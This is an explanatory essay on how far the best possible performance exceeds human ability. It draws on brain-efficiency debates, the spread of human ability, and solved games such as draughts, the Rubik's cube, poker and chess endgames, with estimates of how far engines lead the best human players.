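# How much room there is above human ability, and whether humans are near the limit on important tasks

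## What does it mean to say there is room above human ability?

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance, which is the task's ceiling. The headroom is zero in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), because an adult who has learnt the game never loses and no machine can improve on that. It is enormous for multiplying long numbers, which a pocket calculator does far faster and more accurately than a person can in their head. Most tasks that people care about, such as forecasting a war or designing a drug, lie somewhere between these two, and nobody has established where many of them fall.

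The amount of room above human ability matters for AI risk because it limits how far a superintelligent system, one that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest, can surpass people. Informed people disagree about how much room there is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if researchers build such systems with present methods, says in *The Problem* that "there isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect AI to "blow past" human performance in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks.

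### What sets a ceiling

Logic sets the limit on performance in noughts and crosses, where correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. Physics sets it for a furnace, which cannot release more energy than its fuel holds. The marking scheme sets it in an examination, where a candidate who answers every question correctly scores 100%, even if they could have answered much harder ones.

For predictions, the ceiling depends on the information available. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who always calls heads is right 60% of the time, and nobody can do better without further information about each toss. The remaining 40% is irreducible error, which no predictor can eliminate with the information available because the outcome is partly random or unknowable. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on this concept. They think irreducible error is high in forecasting geopolitical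 events and in persuading people to act against their own interest, and that trained humans are already close to the limit in both. The second claim does not follow from the first. Someone who calls heads or tails at random in the coin example is right only half the time, so they could improve by ten percentage points even though the irreducible error is large.

People can usually measure human performance, but they seldom know the highest performance possible. *Relative ability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong that grades machines from "strictly infrahuman" to "optimal", points out that only knowledge of that limit can rule out performance far above the human level. When a program beats the best humans, its margin of victory proves that there was at least that much room above them. A failure to beat them is weaker evidence, because the humans may be near the limit or the program may be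 bad.

### Which humans?

"Human level" can mean the level of a typical person, the best expert, a team of experts, or people with tools. The choice makes a large difference because people vary widely in how well they perform the tasks that matter to them, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. The essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays. In 2017 researchers compared it with four radiologists, and it did better than three of them. It was therefore better than more than 99% of humanity, most of whom cannot read an X-ray, but worse than one specialist in the study. Whether it counts as superhuman depends on which of those comparisons is meant.

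Writers on advanced AI mostly choose a demanding standard. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets it at "top human expert level" across essentially all cognitive tasks. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) compares AI with the whole population of human brains, because no single brain can match the best person at everything. Under that standard, a machine has to equal both the best chess player at chess and the best surgeon at surgery.

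Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls human-level capability "a moving target", because the fair comparison for an advanced AI system is with people who have the best tools of their day. In her example, an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person in late 2022 with an image generator. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. This is partly right, since people do use tools, but the comparison can also remove headroom by definition. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, a person paired with a program can hardly do better than defer to it, so the pair's strength is the program's strength and doesn't show how near the person alone was to the ceiling.

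Comparisons between machines and people also depend on cost. *Superhuman isn't well specified* also describes the result of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles. The model scored 87.5%, against about 64% for the average paid online worker, but it attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. But AI Impacts notes that even where people are near the limit of quality, a machine can often do the same job faster or more cheaply.

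### Which tasks have headroom?

The most useful classification of tasks comes from Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, who included it in a list of objections to the argument for existential risk from AI. She names three kinds of task that appear to have little room above human ability and four that probably have a lot.

There is little room above human ability on tasks where people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. A machine that follows the rules cannot win at noughts and crosses more often than the best humans do. Nor can it solve Rubik's cubes much more reliably, though it may solve them faster.

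On some tasks, humans already get most of the available value. Grace gives the example of forks, which are useful mostly because they have a handle with prongs on the end. She supposes, for illustration, that present forks are already 95% as good as forks can be. The best possible fork would then be only about 5% better than today's, even if machines found the remaining improvements more than twice as fast as human designers. AI Impacts adds the examples of choosing lunch from a menu and writing down a telephone number.

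Her last low-headroom category is the least intuitive because it covers hard tasks, where improvement can quickly become intractable. Mathematicians have shown that for some classes of problem, the amount of computation limits how well any method can do. In chaotic systems, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so prediction fails after a limited time. She doubts that AI will forecast the weather much further ahead than humans can. "Humans" here has to mean meteorologists with satellites and supercomputers, since a person looking at the sky is nowhere near the limit. A proof that nobody can solve a problem perfectly doesn't show how close people come to the best feasible solution, so this category also needs evidence about human performance.

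Grace classes competitive tasks as having high headroom. Success in them depends on being better than an opponent rather than on reaching a fixed standard, so a little more skill stays valuable for as long as the opponent keeps improving too. She recognizes that these tasks could also be counted as having low headroom. In a zero-sum contest, an AI system can beat the humans, but it cannot gain more than a human winner could. Competition also does not create headroom by itself, because the opponent must still be making mistakes. Noughts and crosses is competitive, but people can learn to play it without mistakes, and a more skilled player cannot beat them.

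There is also likely to be room above human ability on tasks where working twice as fast is twice as good and people are slowed mainly by thinking time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that speed is a serious human limitation but think it is irrelevant in most areas, which do not require rapid calculation or fast reactions. The two positions are compatible, but they differ over how many important tasks are limited by thinking time rather than by the wait for experiments or other people.

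For some tasks, there is reason to believe that the best possible performance is radically better than anything yet seen. Grace suggests that someone might estimate from theory how strong a perfect chess player would be, but says she does not know the answer.

She ends with tasks that humans do by visibly inefficient methods. Before calculators existed, an observer could perhaps have predicted that machines would far outpace people at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in mind and holding digits does not look intrinsically hard. She suspects something similar is true of more intellectual work. She seems to use her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics, and she probably uses her ability to imagine physical objects to do mathematics. Her introspection is weak evidence about economists or mathematicians, but examining how people do a task is a way to look for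 room above human ability without knowing the best possible performance.

Grace regards how much headroom there is in total, across the domains that matter, as an open question. Her guess is "a lot, but it isn't obvious". She also describes what a world with little headroom might look like. Brilliant automated prosecutors would face equally brilliant automated defenders, better advertisements would soon meet better resistance, and science would have a brief golden age before progress slowed again in fields such as medicine, where thinking was never the main bottleneck.

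### Why the choice of scale matters

Even when human performance and the ceiling are both known, the gap between them can look small or large depending on the units. Suppose one worker gets each step of a job right 98% of the time and another 99.9%. The second worker's accuracy is only 1.9 percentage points higher, but they average one mistake per thousand steps instead of twenty.

Now suppose that the job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. If the chance of success at each step is p, the chance of getting through t steps is p^t. The first worker therefore has about a 13% chance of finishing the job (0.98^100), and the second has about a 90% chance (0.999^100). A worker has an even chance of finishing a job that is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this reasoning to show how small gains in the accuracy of language models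 compound.

| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which the chance of success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 10 | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% | 693 |

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the last column to the half-life of a radioactive isotope, since a constant chance of failure at each step produces the same exponential decline.

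The arithmetic is exact, but it rests on idealised assumptions. Sinha and colleagues assume that accuracy stays constant, that steps are independent and that the worker never corrects a mistake. When they had language models keep a running total of numbers over many turns, accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier errors led the models to make more. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments on two open models, in which asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps. Real long tasks can therefore go worse than the table suggests, or better if someone catches the errors in time.

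Whether the twentyfold figure or the 1.9 points is the right measure depends on how serious a mistake is. A postal worker who sorts 1,000 letters at 99.9% accuracy instead of 98% delivers 19 more of them to the right address, which is a small improvement. A surgeon or a spacecraft engineer may face something closer to the 100-step job. Knowing that humans are "already at 98%" is therefore not enough to tell whether the headroom is small.

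Games need a different measure, because a player's results depend on the opposition. Chess players use the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With d = 400 the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. Over 100 games that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a printed table. According to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, the formula closely approximates that table. The table in the current regulations, which FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024, lists 92% for a 400-point gap.

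The formula gives the stronger player 99.0% at a gap of 800 points and 99.9% at 1,200. Those percentages are nearly the same, yet the step from 800 to 1,200 is as long on the Elo scale as the step from 0 to 400. Ratings therefore show differences in strength that are hard to see in winning percentages. However, FIDE describes the scale as "an arbitrary one", and it has no natural zero, so a rating of 3,000 does not mean twice the skill of 1,500. The scale also has no maximum. How far a perfect player could pull ahead depends on the game. In coin-tossing everyone's true rating is the same, and careful adults draw every game of noughts and crosses. A gap of many hundreds of points can open only in a game where the weaker player has plenty of chances to go wrong.

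## Do brains and evolution suggest that humans are near a limit?

Nobody can work out the limit of performance in science or strategy from a set of rules, as one can for noughts and crosses, so much of the argument about how close humans are to the limit starts from human biology. People might well be near it if evolution had pushed intelligence as far as it could go, or if physics left brains no room to improve.

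People who argue that there is a lot of room above human ability usually start with timing. Hominids lived for millions of years without farming, writing or science, and all three appeared in roughly the last 12,000 years. If a species starts to build a civilisation soon after it becomes clever enough, the first species to build one will be barely clever enough, just as the first fish to crawl onto land were presumably bad walkers.

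*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and people with brains much like ours went without farming for most of that time. Something besides intelligence, perhaps climate or population, must have delayed farming, so humans may have been comfortably above the minimum intelligence for civilisation all along. That does not put them near the maximum, and it would be a coincidence if the minimum and maximum were close together.

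MIRI adds that humans are a young species and that evolution "has only begun to explore the design space of generally intelligent minds". Evolution also did not select brains for scientific work. MIRI gives the example of mental arithmetic, where nobody disputes that there is room above human ability. Evolution did select for sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people may be much closer to the limit at recognising faces than at proving theorems.

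### What biology limits

The human birth canal can widen only so far before it hinders walking on two legs, which limits the size of a baby's head. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), lists several more constraints. Brains use a lot of energy, neurons signal slowly and somewhat unreliably, and wiring takes up a larger share of a brain's volume as the brain grows. He sees no obvious reason why extra intelligence should stop being useful at the same point where these constraints happen to limit the brain. He allows, though, that the returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along and still have been large enough for evolution to favor more of it.

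Most of the figures below come from Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a LessWrong essay that argues for the other side. The last row is from Sotala.

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 10 watts | about 300 watts for one high-end graphics processor of 2021 |
| Fastest signalling rate | about 1,000 per second | about 1 billion per second |
| Speed of signals | up to 100 metres per second | about half the speed of light |
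| Storage | up to about 10^15 bits | about 1,000 such processors to hold as much in memory |
| Causal factors in one simulation | about 3 | thousands or tens of thousands |

Computers are about a million times faster than brains on both measures of speed. MIRI puts the ratio at ten million or more, using the switching speed of single transistors rather than the clock speed of a whole chip. The brain does better on power use and storage density. But a computer's owner can expand it by adding processors, which isn't possible with a brain.

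These figures do not translate directly into ability. Sotala warns that adding memory chips to a computer running a simulated brain would not enlarge the brain's working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once, because the limit may lie in how the brain sorts relevant information from irrelevant. He also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who argues that brain size can respond quickly to selection, so if a bigger brain had been enough, evolution would probably have gone from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence faster.

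### How experts think

Sotala tries to say more exactly where a machine could improve on people. Drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein, he divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. An expert recognises a familiar situation and knows at once what to do. In an unfamiliar one, the expert has to imagine how it came about and where each possible action would lead.

Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was oddly quiet. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later, the floor collapsed into a basement fire he had not known about. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein thinks the lieutenant had compared the scene with his memory of many kitchen fires and noticed that it did not fit. With more time,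 he might have mentally simulated a fire that started below.

Klein found that mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six steps from one state to the next, and he suspected that working memory sets the limit. Even so, a professor used only three factors, inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. His main mistake was to believe the government's promise to be ruthless in closing unproductive plants. Less sophisticated experts could name only two of the factors and ran no simulation.

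Sotala thinks an AI system with a larger working memory could simulate many more factors, and could write down its model so that it could tell from each failed prediction which part to correct. It could also investigate several sub-questions at once without losing track of the main one. On pattern recognition, he cites programs that judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. How predictable a field is depends partly on who is predicting. For example, weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory of which signs to look for.

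Part of this advantage disappears when the machine is compared with people who have tools, since economists and meteorologists already run models with thousands of variables. But they cannot build such a model in their heads within minutes, for a question nobody has asked before, and revise it as they go. Sotala concedes that a machine would probably need much more memory and computing power to do this than the models of his day used. Extra variables also help only when there is enough data to estimate their effects.

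His best evidence that people have not reached a plateau comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans over decades. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. The figure was 19% for a separate group selected at one in 10,000, and it is about 1% for the general population. This suggests that differences in ability still affect achievement near the top of the human range. However, more able children may also get better teaching and more encouragement, so ability may not explain the whole difference. Achievement could also level off just above the range of ability studied.

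### Are humans universal learners?

The opposing view is that humans have already crossed the only threshold that matters. The physicist David Deutsch, its best-known defender, calls people "universal explainers". A simple computer can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. In the same way, the argument goes, a person with enough time, paper and motivation can come to understand anything that any mind could. Chimpanzees cannot, so humans differ from them in kind. On this view, a superintelligent system could not differ from humans in the same way, because there would be nothing it could understand that they couldn't. It would be something like a very clever person with a faster brain and a better memory.

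If this is right, it rules out the popular comparison in which humans are to a superintelligent system as ants are to humans. It does not show that there is little room above human ability, because universality concerns what a mind can do eventually and leaves out speed, memory and cost. A person working without sleep at one step a second could in principle finish a billion-step calculation, but it would take about 32 years. A processor that takes a billion steps a second would finish it in one second. Following a proof is also much easier than finding it, so being able to understand every discovery would not mean that humans are near the limit at making discoveries.

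It is also unclear which humans would count as universal learners. Some adults never master decimals despite years of school. If universality is all or nothing, there should be a sharp line between people who have it and people who lack it, and nobody has shown where that line is. If it comes in degrees, a machine might have more of it than the smartest person. Defenders of the idea can answer that people who fail lack only time or interest, which is hard to refute because nobody has unlimited time. Mathematicians have proved that universal computers are possible in theory, but there is no comparable proof about universal learners.

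A better defence of the view is that differences of degree remain but are not worth much. Many useful tasks involve search, and the number of possibilities often grows exponentially. If each further step of a plan multiplies the options by ten, a machine that is a million times faster can look only six steps further ahead. But this holds only if the machine examines every option. Good planners discard most options without examining them, and a better judge of what to discard can see further with no extra speed. Gains in ability also have not always required a huge increase in hardware. Sotala notes that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

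### Is the brain as efficient as physics allows?

Cannell makes a physical argument. Whenever a computer erases a bit of information, it must release at least a certain amount of energy as heat:

minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This is the Landauer limit, and at room temperature it is about 0.02 electronvolts, an electronvolt being a unit of energy on the scale of single electrons. Cannell argues that reliable computing costs much more, nearer one electronvolt per bit, and that sending signals along wires costs energy too. Once he includes both, he finds the brain within a factor of ten or so of the best energy efficiency possible for its size.

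Cannell also explains the slowness of neurons by energy use, which rises in proportion to speed. A brain that uses 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second would need about 10 kilowatts at a million cycles. At a billion, it would need 10 megawatts and be far hotter than the surface of the sun. Evolution produced a brain with a huge memory and a slow clock, which Cannell thinks is the better use of 10 watts. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong post that invited readers to test his claims, summarizes them as placing the brain "near the pareto frontier for practical 10W computers", meaning that an engineer could do little to improve its size, speed, heat or energy use without making another of them worse.

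If he is right, his claim matters mainly for the pace of AI progress. If the brain fell short of the practical limits by a factor of a million, hardware could improve about a millionfold after matching it, and AI systems that designed chips might compress decades of that progress into a much shorter time. But if the brain is already near the limits, little improvement will remain once hardware matches it, so a sudden leap is less likely.

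DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous writer, disputes Cannell's physics in a reply titled *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, arguing that a computer can erase a bit without losing all the energy that represents it, and that there is no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally at less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's estimate of about 6,000 for the brain's analogue method. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, "the kind that humans know how to build now", and agreed that he should say so more consistently. Machines that recover their energy are possible in principle, but he thinks they may never be practical at room temperature.

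Physicists whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2020 also thought the brain was far from the fundamental limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's figure. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert expects that the machinery that carries a bit along an axon, the long fibre through which a neuron sends signals, is also far from that figure. Neither opinion contradicts Cannell's narrower claim about practical machines. However, human axons may already be about as small as physics permits, according to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*.

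Even if Cannell is entirely right about the brain's efficiency, that has little bearing on headroom, which concerns the best performance by any means rather than performance for a given amount of power. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts has a million times the brain's power supply, and childbirth doesn't limit its size. Cannell also excludes the tasks that matter most here. He accepts that brains are probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and he leaves out the methods people learn for discovering theories or investing money.

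He concentrates on vision, and even there his figures show that performance above the human level is possible. On ImageNet, a test that allows five guesses at what a photograph shows, trained humans scored up to 95%. The best programs of 2021 scored about 99%, making roughly a fifth as many errors. He thinks it plausible that people could match the programs after months or years of practice.

### How wide is the human range?

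Some writers try to estimate how much room there is above human ability from how much people differ in ability. Yudkowsky drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse and a chimpanzee far to the left and the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. He reasoned that human brains are nearly identical compared with other possible minds, and that people overrate the differences because they only compare themselves with one another. On this view, AI would go from the village idiot's level to beyond Einstein's very quickly.

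AI Impacts collected evidence that the range of human ability is substantial compared with the range below it. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Machines have also taken a long time to cross the human range. Chess programs took roughly forty years to go from the level of a modest amateur to that of the world champion, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the equivalent distance.

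MIRI instead emphasizes that Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Both accounts can be true, because the gap in skill between a beginner and a professional is much larger than the gap between the weakest professional and the champion.

Differences in productivity may exaggerate differences in underlying ability, because small differences in error rates compound over a long job. In the 1930s, the psychologist David Wechsler compared people on physical and mental capacities that have a natural zero, and found that the best person in a thousand was seldom more than two or three times as good as the worst. Training accounts for much of the remaining difference in productivity. For example, most adults a thousand years ago could not read because they had not been taught.

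Neither side's evidence covers ability above that of the best human. AI Impacts says it does not address how far the scale extends upwards, and Yudkowsky assumes a long line to the right of Einstein without measuring it. The width of the human range does not show how far ability can extend beyond it, just as the gap between the slowest and fastest human runners does not show how fast a cheetah can run.

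AI Impacts also explains why differences in ability between people are weak evidence about how easy the human brain is to improve. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability even if the brain were hard to improve. Similarly, a machine usually gets worse when a random part breaks, but this doesn't show that adding a part would improve it.

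### Unused genetic potential

The physicist Stephen Hsu, who has worked on the genetics of intelligence, thinks human genes could produce far more ability than anyone has shown. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each very slightly, and their effects mostly add up. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are N such variants, all with the same effect, and each person has an even chance of carrying the better version of each. People would then carry N/2 of the better versions on average, with a standard deviation of √N/2. Someone with all of them would be √N standard deviations above average. With N = 10,000, that is 100 standard deviations, which Hsu converts to more than 1,000 IQ points.

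On the same assumptions, the most able person alive, about six standard deviations above average, would have only about 5,300 of the 10,000. Nobody in history would have come close to having them all, because chance alone would practically never produce that combination. Breeding offers some support for this argument, since farmers have bred chickens that weigh several times as much as those of the 1950s, largely by accumulating variants that already existed, although many of these birds have weak legs and hearts.

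The figure of 1,000 is not justified. Geneticists have checked that the effects of variants add up, but only in people who exist, and a person 100 standard deviations above average would be more than fifteen times as far from the average as the most extreme of them. Variants that are harmless alone may do damage together, or they may all push towards a larger brain that the body cannot feed or give birth to. An IQ score also ranks a person against other people, so a score of 1,000 does not correspond to any particular performance. And if many of the worse versions are harmful mutations, replacing them all would repair the existing design without producing a better one.

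A modest version of the claim survives these objections. A person with even a few hundred more of the better genetic variants would be more capable than anyone alive today, if the variants worked together as they do in living people. That person would still have an ordinary human brain that runs on about 10 watts.

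## How far from perfect play are the best human players?

Biology doesn't settle how much room there is above human ability, but people can measure it in some games because researchers have worked out perfect play. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens the result they can guarantee against the best replies. In a game with fixed rules, no luck and no hidden information, either one side can force a win from a given position or both can force a draw. Once a computer has found that result, it is easy to count how often human players make moves that worsen it.

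### Draughts

Draughts, which Americans call checkers, has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Some of the programs used in the proof worked backwards from the end of the game, starting with every position that has one piece on the board, then two pieces, and so on. They worked out the result of each position from the results already found for the positions it leads to. This produced a table of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions in the table.

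The forward search covered only about 10^14 positions. To prove that Black can draw, a program must consider every move White might make, but it needs only one good answer to each. Even so, the project ran from 1989 to 2007, with a break of about five years when the remaining work was too much for the computers of the time.

Top players had believed for decades that draughts was a draw with perfect play. The greatest of them, Marion Tinsley, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* reports seven losses in 45 years and tens of thousands of games. In 1992 he won a world championship match against Chinook, the program Schaeffer's team built, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. He withdrew from a rematch in 1994 because of illness and died eight months later. By 1996 Chinook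 was much stronger than any human.

Tinsley's record against people makes him look closer to perfect than he was, because a mistake loses a game only if the opponent knows how to punish it. Chinook beat him about once in 20 games while it was still making losing mistakes itself. If he had lost to a perfect player at that rate and drawn the rest, he would have scored about 47%, and the maximum against perfect play is 50%. A perfect player might have beaten him more often, but his room for improvement was probably small. Published analysis also contained old errors. Masters believed for 97 years that White would always win from one position, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second, according to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*.

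### Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube has 4.3 × 10^19 positions. In 2010, Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues proved that any of them can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, where a move is any twist of one face (*God's Number is 20*). They split the positions into 2.2 billion sets, then cut that number to 56 million, mainly by symmetry, since turning a cube upside down does not make it harder to solve. For each position, they needed only a solution of 20 moves or fewer, not the shortest one, because one position was already known to need 20. The calculation would have taken a good desktop computer about 35 years, but Google's machines finished it in a few weeks.

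The shortest solution to a scrambled Rubik's Cube averages about 17.7 moves, based on estimates of how many positions need each number of moves. The methods that people memorise typically take more than 40, so an ordinary solver uses over twice as many moves as necessary.

Specialists get much closer in contests that allow an hour to find a short solution. Guinness World Records' *Fewest average moves to complete a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube* lists the record average over three cubes as 19.33 moves, set by Wong Chong Wen of Singapore in March 2026. That is about 9% above the average for perfect play. But a record is the best of many attempts, and easy starting positions may have helped. The three joint winners of the World Cube Association's *FMC World 2026* averaged 20 moves, or 13% above perfect. Four people have found a 16-move solution, but fewer than 3% of positions have a solution that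 short, so they needed a lucky starting position as well as skill.

The room for improvement is therefore around a tenth when measured in moves. It is far larger when measured in time because, according to *Radomil Baran breaks fewest moves world record*, a program can find the shortest solution in seconds.

### Poker

Working backwards from the end doesn't solve poker, because players can't see each other's cards. The best action depends on the opponent's whole strategy, because that determines which hands they would have played the same way. In 2015, researchers nevertheless published a nearly perfect strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which the rules fix bet sizes and cap the number of raises.

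Their program, Cepheus, played against itself. At each of the game's 3 × 10^14 decision points, it kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than its current strategy, and it shifted towards the actions with the highest totals. After 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers, even the best possible opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the basic unit of stakes) per hand on average. The researchers call the game "essentially" solved. If that opponent played Cepheus for 12 hours a day for 70 years, they would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind.

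A perfect poker strategy is one that nobody can beat on average. It does not always win as much as possible, since a player who exploits a weak opponent's habits could win more than Cepheus does.

Visitors to a website later played about 3.6 million hands against Cepheus. For the 821 who played at least 500 hands, the researchers divided each person's games into two sets, ranked the players on one set and measured their losses on the other, so that a lucky run could not make a weak player look strong. The best fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Someone who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths, so these players covered almost nine-tenths of the distance between folding everything and perfect play. The remaining gap is large by poker standards, since professionals hope to win about 50 thousandths per hand from weaker opponents.

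The best professionals were probably closer to perfect play. An earlier program, Polaris, narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007, and an improved version narrowly won in 2008. Both versions lost less to Cepheus than the best fifth of the visitors did.

Luck makes this kind of headroom hard to notice. The outcome of one hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so a player who loses an average of 0.087 big blinds per hand would need to play roughly 9,000 hands to clearly distinguish the loss from bad luck.

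### Chess endgames

Nobody has solved chess, which has somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 positions. But programmers have used the backwards method to build complete tables, called tablebases, for positions with only a few pieces left. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan used the tables for six pieces or fewer to check human moves. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Their data included 880,000 positions from tournament games between the world's strongest players, and 24.6 million from an online server where amateurs play, mostly with three minutes per player for the whole game.

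Even the best players blundered at a rate that the study calls "non-trivial", although these are the simplest positions in chess and textbooks cover them at length. The error rate depended heavily on how many ways there were to go wrong. A simple formula fits the data fairly well. If a position offers g good moves and b blunders,

chance of a blunder = b/(c × g + b),

where c is how strongly the player favours any one good move over any one blunder. The best fit for the tournament players was about 100, compared with 15 for the amateurs. With ten good moves and ten blunders, a tournament player would go wrong about 1% of the time. With two good moves and 18 blunders, the figure rises to about 8%. The amateurs' figures would be 6% and 38%, though part of the difference comes from their having so little time.

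Chess players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, made errors more often in positions where 90% of the possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were blunders. So experts who rarely make errors in routine positions may still have a lot of room to improve in difficult ones.

### How far ahead are chess engines?

For a full game of chess, the best available standard is an engine, a program that plays the game. Stockfish 17.1 was first in May 2026, at 3792, on a blitz list published by CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test engines. Its developers have since released two stronger versions. The top-rated human, Magnus Carlsen, was at 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The highest rating any human has reached is Carlsen's 2882 in 2014.

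Under the Elo formula, a gap of 988 points means Carlsen would score 0.34 points per 100 games, or about one draw in 150 games and no wins. But the formula requires both ratings to be on the same scale, and these are on different scales. The Elo scale has no natural zero, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change the predicted results of games between engines. Top humans now rarely play engines in rated games, so there are few results for aligning the two scales.

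Even engines' ratings differ from list to list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. The lists cover two variants of chess that shuffle the pieces' starting squares, and each list has its own set of opponents. An engine's rating also depends on its computer and thinking time, and CCRL's blitz games are much faster than the games that determine Carlsen's rating.

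Another estimate doesn't rely on the engine lists. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion using a thousandth of his time. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of about 242 Elo points. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, so with equal time the engine would have been about 726 points ahead.

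| Comparison | Gap in Elo points | Human's expected score in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish in 2021 and Carlsen's peak rating | 665 | 2.1 |
| Stockfish 11 and the human champion, from the time estimate | 726 | 1.5 |
| Stockfish 17.1 and Carlsen in 2026 | 988 | 0.34 |

The first row uses the ratings from Thompson and colleagues. The estimates differ by more than 300 points, but all of them imply that the best human would lose almost every game.

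### How strong is a perfect chess player?

The gap between the best human players and the best engine is only a minimum for the headroom in chess. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), computer scientist Ed Felten explains how to estimate the full gap. Suppose a player makes a mistake on 1% of moves and each game lasts 50 moves. She averages one mistake every two games, so Felten treats half of her games as perfect. Against a perfect opponent, she would break even in those games. If she lost all the others, she would still score 25%, which puts her no more than about 200 Elo points below perfect play.

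Felten's figures are slightly pessimistic because some games contain more than one mistake. The chance of 50 correct moves in a row is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The player would then score at least 30%, and the gap would be at most about 145 points.

Felten reports research by Ken Regan, another computer scientist, that put perfect play at a rating of about 3600. The best engines were then rated 3400 to 3500 and had been gaining about 50 points a year, so Felten expected progress to level off within a few years. Direct matches between engine versions are better evidence against this forecast than CCRL's figure of 3792, which may be on a different scale from Regan's estimate. Stockfish's developers found that version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. This means that eight years after Felten's forecast,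 the best engine was still making mistakes that its successor could exploit.

The method also requires a way to count mistakes. Tablebases can do this when only a few pieces are left on the board. Earlier in the game, the count has to come from another engine, which will miss any mistake it would have made itself.

Perfect play also doesn't correspond to a single rating. Several moves often preserve a draw, and some are harder for the opponent to answer than others. Anderson and colleagues note that their definition of a blunder ignores this difference. A perfect player who chose among the drawing moves at random would never lose a drawn position, but might draw with weak opponents whom Stockfish would have beaten, so Stockfish could have the higher rating in a pool of weak players.

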